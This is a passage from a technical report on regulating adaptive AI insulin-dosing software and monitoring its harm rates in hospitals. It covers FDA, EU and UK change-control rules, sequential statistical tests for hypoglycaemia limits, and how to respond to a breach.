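The guidance covers both updates that people approve and release and updates that software makes automatically. The FDA describes a range from devices updated once a year or less, which are "primarily 'locked'", to devices that adapt continuously during use. It is willing to consider plans for automatic updates but calls them more complex, and it suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change. The plan should also state whether an update will apply everywhere or only to a particular hospital or patient.

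Updates released as fixed versions fit the guidance more easily, because the company can test each version and withhold it if it fails. A policy that changed its rule after every patient would never stay the same long enough for a test that needs thousands of patient-days.

One solution is to test the boundaries instead of every version. Suppose the policy may learn only one number, which multiplies every dose and must stay between 0.9 and 1.1. The company could test the policy at both ends of the range before authorisation. If lows become more common as doses rise, and the rate at 1.1 is within the limit, every permitted version keeps lows within the limit for the patients in the test. This guarantee can still fail when the population shifts, because a multiplier of 1.1 may cause more lows in the new patients. The approach is also impractical for a neural network with thousands of adjustable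 numbers, which has far too many combinations to test.

The FDA does not appear to have authorised any treatment device that continuously relearns its rule from patients. Automated insulin pumps come closest, but between software releases they update only an estimate of each user's insulin needs. The FDA's experience with these pumps therefore supports adapting a few numbers within fixed limits, but provides little evidence about a policy that can rewrite its whole dosing rule.

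### Few manufacturers use these plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of 794 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA did not publish its final guidance on these plans until December 2024, so many manufacturers had to prepare their submissions without it.

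Public information about the plans was often incomplete. It included a list of changes for 90% of them, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. The FDA may have received details that manufacturers did not publish, so the plans themselves may have been complete. But the gaps make it harder for a hospital to know what it is agreeing to when it buys a device.

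Of the manufacturers with a notification plan, 70% said they would change the labelling or instructions, 33% would show a notice in the software and 30% would contact users directly. Some planned more than one method. A change in the instructions is easy to miss on a busy ward. Clinicians who have learned when to distrust an insulin policy need to know that its behaviour has changed, or they may correct for a fault that no longer exists and overlook a new one.

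Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and say the barriers have not been identified. Inexperience is probably not the main barrier, since manufacturers with varying levels of experience had obtained plans. Some companies may have had no significant changes in mind.

### Software built on someone else's model

Some future treatment software will use generative AI, which produces text or other content and may give different answers to the same question. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it would inform future guidance.

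The paper matters for changing software because many generative products rely on a general-purpose "foundation model" from another company. If the supplier updates this model, a hospital's prescribing agent could start behaving differently even though the device manufacturer has changed nothing. A plan that covers only the manufacturer's own updates would miss this. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the paper's 26 questions include whether to use master files for foundation models. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information that device manufacturers can refer to in their submissions. This would help the FDA assess the original model, but manufacturers would still need to know about each update before it reached patients.

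The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That exchange protects patients only if hospitals can detect harm quickly. The FDA has given ECRI, a patient safety non-profit, a contract to study how to measure the performance of AI devices in hospitals. The work could help establish which measurements are practical, but the contract does not itself set up a monitoring system.

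*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) proposes concentrating extra monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and relying on existing safety processes for the rest. An insulin policy that keeps learning would clearly qualify for the extra monitoring. A locked policy should also get it if its patients are changing, though a regulator might leave it out because its outputs are predictable.

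### The European Union

A dosing policy in the EU has to satisfy two sets of rules. One is the Medical Device Regulation, which puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on the harm a wrong decision could cause. Systems that measure a patient and adjust treatment automatically are generally in class III, the highest, whereas the US puts automated insulin dosing in its middle class. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess any device in class IIa or higher before it can be sold in the EU.

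An AI device that needs this outside assessment is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Under Article 43, the notified body checks the Act's requirements as part of its assessment under device law, so the device does not need a separate assessment.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the system later learns from. For the insulin policy, this would include the risk that a wrong estimate of the doses frail patients can tolerate leads to dosing data that seem to confirm it. The article sets no acceptable rate of harm, so the developer still needs a separate safety limit.

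Article 43 of the AI Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, it makes an exception for changes that the developer defined in advance, included in the technical documentation and submitted for the original assessment. This documentation resembles the change plan that the FDA authorises in the US, and companies could reuse much of the work. However, the exception applies only to that Act, so a change may still need the notified body's approval under device law. FDA authorisation of a plan does not count as approval in Europe.

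These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk rules, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices. Device law applies in the meantime. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would no longer apply to them directly, so the rules could change again before they take effect.

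The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on sale when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A manufacturer might therefore postpone updating an old policy, even though the patient population has changed, if the update would bring the whole device under the new rules.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, manufacturers still follow the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate most machine-learning software. Much decision-support software falls into class I, the lowest-risk class, so its manufacturer can declare that it meets the rules without an outside assessment. Software that controls an insulin pump is in a higher class because the pump delivers a drug. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

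The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, plans to move more software into higher risk classes. One of its projects, Ship of Theseus, concerns software that changes after sale. The name comes from the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced.

In 2023, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published five shared principles for change plans. A plan should be limited to specific changes, based on risk, supported by evidence and clear to users, and should cover the device's whole life. But the principles are not law, and Great Britain appears to have no equivalent of section 515C that would let a manufacturer make significant changes under an authorised plan.

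The MHRA has made more progress on testing and monitoring. Its AI Airlock, launched in 2024, lets selected developers work through regulatory problems with the agency before their products are in general use. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had stricter duties to collect and report safety data after sale. In September 2025, the agency set up a National Commission to advise it on new rules for AI in health care. Until those rules take effect, a British hospital that buys a class I dosing tool may have to judge the evidence for the tool and each update largely by itself.

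### Flexibility against evidence

Companies argue that slow permission can harm patients. If a locked policy starts recommending the wrong doses because its patients have changed, it will keep doing so while the update is under review. A company may also put off a useful improvement because the submission costs too much. Agency staff said in the FDA webinar that commenters on the draft guidance had asked the FDA to allow more types of change in a plan.

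Critics reply that the evidence for many devices is too weak to build on. A review in *PLOS Digital Health* found that only 3 of 1,357 cleared AI devices had been tested on patient-centred outcomes. AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes another study, in which 60 of 950 devices were linked to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before sale missed problems that appeared in use.

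Both sets of figures cover all kinds of AI devices, most of which analyse images. The evidence for automated insulin dosing is probably stronger than these figures suggest, because the special controls require clinical data and researchers have tested several of these systems in randomised trials. The recall figures also do not separate recalls caused by poor AI from those caused by ordinary software faults.

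The critics' point still matters for a change plan because the usual test compares a new version with an old one. Matching the old version's performance doesn't show that the new one helps patients unless the old one has been shown to help them. The companies' argument is strongest for small, reversible changes to a policy that has already done well in a trial, such as retraining an insulin policy on more patients of the same kind. It is much weaker for a sepsis policy supported only by an estimate from past records, because the company would be asking for permission to change a treatment before anyone knew whether the first version worked.

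## Monitoring whether the limit still holds

Once a policy is in use, someone has to check that it still meets its limit, but few developers have planned for this. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. For the insulin policy, the hospital has to notice when lows (glucose below 54 mg/dL) start to follow more than 2% of patient-days. It has to notice early enough to protect later patients, without stopping the policy whenever a few lows happen by chance.

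### What to record

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as kidney function, steroid dose, and the number and timing of glucose tests | Before the dose | A change in the patients or in how staff measure them |
| Dose recommended, dose given and software version | At once | A jump in dosing, or a gap between advice and practice |
| Shield actions, such as capped doses, blocked doses and abstentions | At once | A policy that is reaching its caps more often |
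| Overrides, with the clinician's reason | Within minutes | Doses that staff no longer trust |
| Near misses, such as glucose of 54 to 70 mg/dL or sugar given to stop a fall | Within hours | Growing danger before the limit breaks |
| Lows below 54 mg/dL | Within 24 hours | Whether the limit holds |
| Seizures, falls, deaths and readmissions | Days to months | Whether patients are being injured |

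Only the count of lows directly shows whether the limit still holds. The hospital needs that count and the number of patient-days it covers for each subgroup with its own limit, along with a record of how often staff test.

*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* recommends keeping records in a searchable log with synchronised times, so that investigators can reconstruct what information the software had and what it did at each decision. The records should also cover the programs around the policy, since some of the worst faults in the Oralytics trial arose outside its algorithm. They also have to be kept long enough to be analysed. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of monitoring for chest X-ray software, the platform deleted raw data after 30 days, and the researchers extracted one site's data too late to report on its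 inputs or the software's outputs.

### Why a change in inputs is a poor alarm

Input data arrive before outcome data, so a change in inputs can give an early warning, but inputs can also change without any increase in harm. If a ward admits more young patients with healthy kidneys, the inputs will look different, and low blood sugar will probably become rarer. Harm can also increase while the inputs stay the same, as when a hospital doubles a steroid dose that the record shows only as "yes".

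*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates both problems with a simulated mental-health classifier. One monitor compared 22 inputs with their original distributions at each step. It raised occasional alerts before anything had changed, because some of the comparisons will look unusual by chance. Its alerts also did not track the size of the real change. Standard tests on the three most influential inputs detected no change, even though the classifier's performance was falling.

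Monitoring an input is more useful when the hospital already knows how it affects harm, as with the one-third threshold for kidney impairment in the earlier example.

### Control charts and repeated tests

Hospitals have long used control charts, which plot a count over time and flag values that ordinary variation would rarely produce. A ward with 40 patients on insulin has 280 patient-days a week. If lows occur on 2% of patient-days, the ward should see an average of 5.6 a week, with a standard deviation of 2.3. A common rule sets the upper control limit three standard deviations above the average, so 13 lows in a week would trigger an alarm. If the rate stayed at 2%, chance alone would trigger an alarm about once every four years.

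If the rate doubled to 4%, the weekly count would have about a one-in-three chance of reaching 13, and the alarm would take three weeks on average. A rise to 3% would take about three months to detect. The chart is slow because it uses only one week's count at a time. Four consecutive weeks with 11 lows each would not trigger it, even though that is almost twice the expected number.

An ordinary significance test keeps the chance of a false alarm at the intended level only if staff run it once, at a time chosen in advance, and not every morning on all the data so far. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using simulated data whose true average never changed. The error rate of a standard method stayed at the intended 10% when they used it once, but quickly exceeded 10% when they repeated the calculation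 as data arrived. If the true rate were exactly at the limit and staff kept checking indefinitely, they would be certain to get a false alarm eventually. Testing each month's data separately does not help much, because a 5% chance of a false alarm each month gives a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

Dividing the 5% among all the planned tests restores the guarantee, but Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this makes real changes much harder to detect. Tests that are valid at any time avoid this problem because staff can check them as often as they like.

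### A running test of the 2% limit

One such test measures the evidence against the policy with a number that starts at 1. The hospital multiplies this number by 2 after each patient-day with a low and by about 0.98 after each patient-day without one. If the number reaches 20, the alarm goes off.

The two factors compare the 2% limit with an alternative rate of 4%. A low is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%, which gives 0.04/0.02 = 2. A day without a low is slightly less likely, which gives 0.96/0.98, or 0.9796. After t patient-days with k lows:

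evidence = 2^k × (0.96/0.98)^(t − k)

With 8 lows in 400 patient-days, exactly 2%, the evidence is 0.08. With 16 lows it is 24, and the alarm has gone off.

The threshold of 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. At a true rate of 2%, the average factor is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. It cannot reach 20 in more than one hospital in 20, because the average across all hospitals would then exceed 1. Statisticians often describe the test as a bet, in which a gambler who starts with one pound and plays a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 pounds.

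The delay before a true alarm comes from the average growth of the evidence's logarithm. At a true rate of 4%, this is 0.04 × ln 2 + 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.98), or about 0.0079 per patient-day. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so an alarm takes roughly 380 patient-days, or a week and a half on the 40-patient ward. At a true rate of 3%, the growth is only a tenth as fast, and an alarm takes roughly 3,800 patient-days, or more than three months. (Both averages are slightly longer in practice, because the last low usually carries the evidence past 20.)

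The hospital has to choose the alternative before it sees the data, and this choice matters a lot. The table gives the approximate average number of patient-days before an alarm.

| True rate of lows | Test aimed at 3% | Test aimed at 4% | Test aimed at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 22,000 | May never alarm | May never alarm |
| 3% | 1,350 | 3,800 | May never alarm |
| 4% | 470 | 380 | May never alarm |
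| 8% | 130 | 80 | 60 |

When the true rate is below about 2.9%, the evidence from a test aimed at 4% shrinks on average. At 2.5%, which already breaks the limit, the chance that this test ever raises an alarm is at most about 30%, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the limit holds. The test aimed at 3% looks like the better choice, since it needs only 90 more patient-days than the 4% test to detect a rate of 4%. The hospital could also run several tests and average their evidence, which keeps the 5% guarantee.

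### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds even if patient-days aren't independent, as long as the chance of a low on each one is at most 2% given everything that has already happened. This condition can fail even when the average rate is within the limit, because a patient who had a low yesterday is more likely to have another today. One fragile patient with four lows in a week would multiply the evidence by about 16, and a fifth low could set off the alarm. The hospital could treat each stay as a single observation, which removes this problem but makes evidence accumulate more slowly.

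Testing subgroups also delays detection. If the hospital runs one test overall and one for each of the two kidney groups, it has three chances of a false alarm. Raising each threshold from 20 to 60 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, but the overall test then takes about 520 patient-days instead of 380 to detect a 4% rate. With 20 subgroups, the threshold is 400. If one group had a 2% limit and a true rate of 4%, detecting this would take about 755 of the group's own patient-days, or more than six months if the group makes up a tenth of the ward.

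Testing a group separately can be worth the delay. In the earlier example, lows in patients with kidney impairment rose from 4% to 10% of patient-days, but the overall rate rose only from 1.3% to 1.9% because these patients accounted for a tenth of all patient-days. The overall alarm would probably never go off. A separate test of the group's 4.5% limit, designed to detect a 10% rate and with a threshold of 60, would raise an alarm after about 155 of the group's patient-days, or five to six weeks on the ward.

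Near misses can give an earlier warning because they are more common. In the Johns Hopkins records, 4.2% of patient-days were followed by a reading of 70 or below and 1.2% by one below 54. If both rates doubled, a test designed to detect a doubling would need about 175 patient-days using readings of 70 or below and about 640 using readings below 54. But the two rates may not rise together, so an alarm based on near misses is a reason to investigate rather than evidence that the limit no longer holds.

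### When the patients change late

This test takes longer to raise an alarm if the policy starts well. After 1,000 patient-days at exactly 2%, the evidence will typically have fallen to about 0.002. If the rate then doubles, the evidence has to rise from that low value, so the alarm takes about 1,180 patient-days instead of 380. This delay is a serious weakness for a hospital worried about population shift.

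The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart solves it by never letting the score fall below its starting point. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the formula that hospitals use to monitor surgeons:

new score = max(0, old score + W)

The two possible values of W are the logarithms of the same two factors, so in the insulin example W is +0.693 for a low and −0.021 otherwise. A threshold of 3.0 corresponds to evidence of 20. A CUSUM chart detects a 4% rate in an average of about 290 patient-days or less, no matter when the change occurs.

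In exchange, the hospital gives up the 5% guarantee. Because the score keeps restarting, a CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, so designers describe the chart by the average time between false alarms. At a true rate of 2%, that time would be about 3,300 patient-days for this chart, or 12 weeks on the ward. Raising the threshold to 4.6, which corresponds to evidence of 100, would increase it to about 19,000 patient-days but also increase the detection delay to about 490. That seems a reasonable tradeoff if each alarm means suspending the policy.

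A risk-adjusted CUSUM compares each outcome with that patient's expected risk. It can show that the policy is performing worse for similar patients, but it may not signal when sicker patients push the overall rate above 2%. A hospital with an overall limit therefore needs the unadjusted chart too. The adjustment also depends on what the hospital records. The chest X-ray study adjusted only for age and sex, which may miss other differences in case mix, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

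### Shifts of unknown form

The insulin test counts a yes-or-no harm and is designed to detect a chosen alternative. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a more general method that works for any harm score with a fixed range. Before release, developers calculate an upper bound on the model's average error. During use, they keep recalculating a lower bound on its average error since release, using a formula that stays valid however often they check. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than an agreed tolerance. The method can also use a fixed limit, such as 2%. The data can keep drifting in any way as long as the observations are independent.

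An alarm that tracks errors can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and set the alarm to detect a 10-percentage-point rise in errors. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit slightly was consistently harmful, although it looked like the mildest to a person. An alarm triggered by any change in the images would not have distinguished it from the others.

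Averaging since release has a cost, however. If lows occurred on 1% of the first 1,000 patient-days and 4% after that, the average since release would not pass 2% for another 500 patient-days. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead test whether the current risk has exceeded the limit at any point, without assuming independence. They multiply the evidence after each observation by:

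1 + λ × (z − ε)

Here z is the observed harm, ε is the limit and λ is the size of the bet. With ε at 0.02 and λ at about 1.02, the formula gives the factors in the insulin example. Timans and colleagues adjust λ as data arrive, so the hospital no longer has to guess the alternative. λ rises when recent harm is well above the limit and falls to zero when harm is at or below it, so the evidence stops shrinking while the policy is doing well.

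They tried this on satellite images showing land use change over five years and on records of a ship's turbine as it wore out, with a 10% limit on errors and a 10% chance of a false alarm. Comparing the running average with the limit raised alarms too early. Their test kept false alarms under control, and on the satellite images it was the fastest method that did so. Using only recent data shortened the delay further but made the test more sensitive to misleading runs.

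Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, address a different question, which is whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. Applied to insulin, their method would work like this:

1. Predict the glucose that will follow each dose, and measure the error when the reading arrives.
2. Rank that error among the errors for a reference group of earlier patients. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
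3. Bet against this, so that the evidence grows if unusual ranks keep appearing.
4. Run a second monitor on the inputs alone. If it detects a change, give more weight to reference patients who resemble the new ones.

The reweighting lets the method adapt to a mild change in case mix without raising an alarm. If both monitors raise an alarm, the new patients are probably too unlike the old ones for reweighting to work. If only the main monitor raises one, the response to treatment has probably changed, as it would if a steroid dose were doubled without being recorded.

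In a survey of Americans' medical spending, a harmless change in the mix of people set off a standard monitor but not WATCH. When Prinster and colleagues changed the response instead, WATCH raised the alarm after an average of 116 to 190 observations across three datasets, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. The comparison somewhat favors WATCH, because it reacts to any unexplained change in the errors, whereas the other method requires evidence that a particular kind of failure has become more common. WATCH would warn a hospital early that doses may no longer have their expected effect, but it would not show that lows had passed 2%.

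The guarantee also requires that new data not depend on the order of earlier values, though they may depend on which values occurred. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a later revision, a correction that does not affect their experiments. A policy that learns continuously might violate the condition, because its current rule, and therefore its patients' glucose, can depend on the order in which earlier patients arrived.

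### Late and missing outcomes

Insulin dosing is easy to monitor because the hospital knows within a day whether a patient's blood sugar has dropped too low. If a sepsis policy has a limit on deaths within 90 days, the first complete outcome takes three months to arrive. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method accepts outcomes in late batches without losing its guarantee against false alarms, but no method can use outcomes before they arrive. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, when outcomes were available immediately, an alarm based on them went off soon after performance fell. With delays of months to years, which are realistic in mental health, the alarm never went off during the simulation.

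Delayed outcomes are more misleading when the delay differs between treatments. Suppose a sepsis policy postpones some deaths from the first week to the third without preventing any. At two weeks, the policy will look safer than usual care. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) explains that such differences in delay invalidate most tests designed for continuous checking, because the treatment affects which outcomes have arrived by a given date. A simple precaution is to count each patient only after a fixed period, such as 28 days, even if the outcome is known sooner.

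Some outcomes stay unknown unless someone pays to measure them. Finger-prick tests miss many lows at night, and a hospital may be able to afford continuous sensors for only a few patients. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true outcomes with many predicted ones. In their method's simplest form:

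estimated harm = predicted harm in unmeasured patients + (true harm − predicted harm) in measured patients

If a model predicted lows on 2.5% of days in patients with sensors, but they had lows on 4%, its predictions were 1.5 percentage points too low. If it predicts lows on 3% of days in patients without sensors, adding that difference gives an estimate of 4.5%. As long as the patients with sensors are a random sample, a poor model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. If staff put sensors only on patients they are worried about, the correction will be wrong for everyone else.

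Zhang and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with one true label and 15 predicted labels at each step. Errors passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a method that used only the true labels. A method that used no true labels never raised it. The improvement is modest, and they allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which a hospital would probably find too high. In a test on a question-answering language model, better predictions led to earlier alarms, on average at step 450 with the strongest labelling model and 509 with the weakest.

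Text in the medical record is another source of predicted outcomes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging model's output. It warns that the extracted labels can also be wrong, so the hospital has to monitor both models.

### When treatment removes the outcome being counted

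Suppose an insulin policy's doses would cause low blood sugar on 5% of patient-days if nobody intervened, but nurses notice the fall and give sugar in time on three of every five such days. The hospital records low blood sugar on 2% of days. If the doses get worse and would now cause it on 6% of days, but the nurses become more watchful and prevent two-thirds of those cases, the recorded rate is still 2%. The ward is within its limit, since the limit concerns what happens to patients, but the policy has become more dangerous. If the policy moved to a ward with fewer nurses, the recorded rate could rise within days. Records of rescue sugar and overrides would show the problem sooner.

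The problem is more direct for prediction models, because a correct warning looks false if it leads clinicians to prevent the predicted event. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) considers models that predict what will happen without extra treatment. Monitoring only untreated patients avoids the problem, but most of them are at low risk.

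Feng and colleagues show that monitoring untreated patients can still work if the hospital compares predicted and actual outcomes among patients with similar predicted risk. The method also requires either that the recorded information account for the decision to treat or that any hidden difference between treated and untreated patients stay constant, and neither condition is easy to check. In simulations of a change that mainly affected high-risk patients, the alarm took much longer to sound when clinicians trusted the model too much, because they treated nearly all the patients in whom the change would have been visible.

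They also replayed the method on records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. A locked model that predicted nausea after anaesthesia would have triggered an alarm in late 2020, and the change appeared from the chart to have begun in May. The researchers could not say whether the cause was a new drug routine, a different mix of operations or the effects of COVID-19. When they retrained the model after every ten patients, using 40% of the data for retraining and the rest for monitoring, no alarm went off. Retraining can therefore repair a model before a monitor detects the fault. But in their simulation of a large shift, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 observations while the model was still wrong.

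### Randomising some patients

Randomizing some patients' treatment is the most reliable way to learn what would have happened under a different treatment. A hospital could assign a random 10% of patients to usual care, the fallback, and compare their lows with everyone else's. This test suits a limit stated as a margin against usual care.

But a small comparison group provides little information. In 100 days on the 40-patient ward, a 10% share would yield 400 patient-days and about eight lows. The estimated rate under usual care would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.6% and 3.4%.

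Randomisation does not always speed up detection either. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated clinicians deciding whether to schedule an early follow-up visit after a model predicted readmission risk. Randomising patients gave faster alarms when the change affected those who had a visit, the less common option, but slower alarms when it affected those who did not. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest in some of the 12 settings and among the slowest in others.

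The ethical objection to randomising is that patients in the comparison group go without a treatment the hospital believes is better. How serious this is depends on the evidence for the policy. In the iNCDSS trial, the software did about as well as senior endocrinologists, so patients assigned to similar specialists would lose little. It would be much harder to justify withholding an automated insulin pump from someone whose glucose it has been controlling well. The hospital would also need a rule for ending the randomisation if one group did clearly worse.

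Milder forms of randomisation may be enough. When clinicians regard 20 and 22 units of insulin as equally reasonable, the software could choose between them at random and record the probability it used. This would show how patients respond to slightly different doses without giving anyone a dose that a doctor would reject, though it could not show the effect of a much larger change. Hospitals can also randomise measurement instead of treatment. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that software has classed as normal. Similarly, hospitals could give glucose sensors to a random sample of patients on insulin, with an alert to staff if glucose became dangerously low.

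### Monitoring on live software

Mayo Clinic has published one of the most detailed accounts of monitoring AI in daily use. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging algorithms, built by a Mayo team, that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Software emails staff when a run fails. Each week the team uses control charts and other plots to check use, failures and changes in patients or scanner settings, and each algorithm has an annual review.

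The charts mostly showed ordinary faults. Two algorithms' weekly runs fell to zero, one because someone had renamed a type of scan and the other because the clinic had changed its computer systems. A sudden peak in activity came from a new user who was approving results from the wrong algorithm. Problems like these could also stop an insulin policy, and testing harm rates would not explain them. But the Mayo algorithms process images rather than choose treatments, and the team did not test whether a rate of patient harm stayed within a limit.

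Stanford Health Care also uses a monitoring framework, which according to *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers whether the system is working, how well it performs and what effect it has. No hospital appears to have published results from an anytime-valid test of harm caused by a live treatment policy. The arithmetic can be done in a spreadsheet, so the obstacle is more likely to be data and staffing. IHI, a health care quality non-profit, notes that hospitals cannot yet buy ready-made tools that continuously track performance by subgroup, and that most health systems lack the staff and money to do this comprehensively themselves.

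## Responding to a breach and releasing an update

When the alarm goes off on the 40-patient ward, lows have probably become more common than the 2% limit allows. Finding out why may take weeks. Patients who have already received the policy's doses can't wait that long, so the response starts with them.

### The first day

1. Check the patients. Long-acting insulin injected last night keeps working for about a day, even if someone switches off the software this morning. Nurses need to test glucose more often, especially overnight.
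2. Cancel any recommended doses that nobody has given yet. A clinician then prescribes new ones using the fallback, such as the ward's dosing table.
3. Stop all learning and automatic updates, and save the software version, its inputs and its logs. Investigators cannot reconstruct a fault if the rule has changed since.
4. Warn the manufacturer and every other ward using the same version. ECRI, the patient safety non-profit, has also opened its reporting network to AI errors, according to Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*.

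Someone must have the authority to take these steps at any hour. In November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said health systems should settle the question "Who has the authority?" before they introduce a tool. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) divides the question into three decisions: overriding the device immediately, suspending it across a unit, and judging that it is safe to restart.

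For the insulin policy, any nurse or doctor should be able to refuse a dose, and the senior nurse or pharmacist on duty should be able to suspend the policy across the ward. If the policy causes lows on 4% of patient-days and the fallback would cause them on 2%, waiting a week for a committee would lead to between five and six extra lows on the ward. A committee is better suited to deciding when to restart the policy, because that requires evidence that the problem is fixed. Health Data Management suggests drills and incident reviews to test whether such a protocol works. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that some health systems now design the off switch before an AI tool launches.

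### When stopping is also dangerous

Switching to the fallback helps only if it is safer than the policy. Doctors who have accepted nearly every recommendation for two years have had little practice at setting doses, and newer doctors may never have done it on that ward. The fallback may also suit the new patients poorly. For example, if they are unusually sensitive to insulin, a dosing table written for earlier patients might cause low blood sugar on 5% of patient-days, compared with 4% under the policy.

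The hospital will often not know whether the adaptive policy or the fallback table is worse, because few recent patients have been treated using the table. It could use the table for one week in every quarter, which would keep staff in practice and show how current patients do on it.

Stopping a policy abruptly can itself cause harm. A person with type 1 diabetes whose insulin pump stops can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within hours. Milder options include lowering the dose cap, requiring a second clinician to approve each dose, or keeping the policy only for patients whose group is still within its limit.

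A written table does have the advantage of being quick to change in an emergency. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* points out that people can edit an explicit rule by hand after a sudden change in practice, whereas a learned system has no records of the new practice to retrain on. A pharmacist could, for example, add a line for patients on steroids that same afternoon.

### Finding the cause

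| Cause | What the records would show | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | A sudden start, often on the day of a software change and often on one ward | Compare the values the policy received with the laboratory's originals, then rerun the policy on the correct ones |
| Case mix | The same rate of lows within each group, but more patients in high-risk groups | Apply the old group rates to the new mix |
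| Changed care or measurement | Lows that cluster at certain hours, or that rise with the number of tests | Compare readings from times of day when staff tested both before and after; ask about meals, staffing and protocols |
| Changed response | Lower glucose after a given dose than similar patients had before | Plot the gap between expected and actual glucose by date and by other drugs taken |

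A breach may have more than one cause. Suppose 20% of patient-days used to involve kidney impairment, and lows followed 4% of those days and 1% of the rest, or 1.6% overall. Now 40% of patient-days involve kidney impairment, and lows follow 3.1% overall. If the rate in each group had stayed the same, the new mix would have produced an overall rate of 2.2%. Case mix therefore explains 0.6 percentage points of the 1.5-point rise, and the hospital has to look for other causes of the remaining 0.9.

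A change in care can look like a change in how patients respond to treatment. For example, a late dinner and greater sensitivity to insulin both lower glucose after a dose. The time of day helps to distinguish them, because a late dinner mostly affects evening readings, while a more sensitive patient tends to have low readings all day. Sometimes the records aren't enough to identify the cause. With the San Francisco nausea model, researchers could tell when the change happened but not why.

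### Choosing a remedy

If a data fault caused the breach, the hospital should repair it and search for patients who received wrong doses. If the policy is dangerous only for patients with kidney impairment, the hospital can restrict it to other patients while the developers work on safer doses. It should withdraw the policy if nobody can find the cause, or if the repaired policy does no better than the fallback. The other two remedies, recalibration and retraining, change the policy itself.

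Recalibration keeps the model and corrects its output, usually with two numbers:

corrected prediction = a + b × original prediction

If the glucose model inside an insulin policy predicts 20 mg/dL too high for everyone, replacing each prediction with a + b × prediction, where a is −20 and b is 1, corrects the error. Estimating these two numbers takes far less data than refitting a neural network. According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), recalibration works while the model still ranks patients correctly, but it cannot correct for a change in the underlying relationship between inputs and outcomes. Suppose a quarter of patients are on steroids and the model predicts 30 mg/dL too low for them, but 10 too high for everyone else. The average error is zero, so changing a cannot help, and the steroid patients need a model that accounts for the drug.

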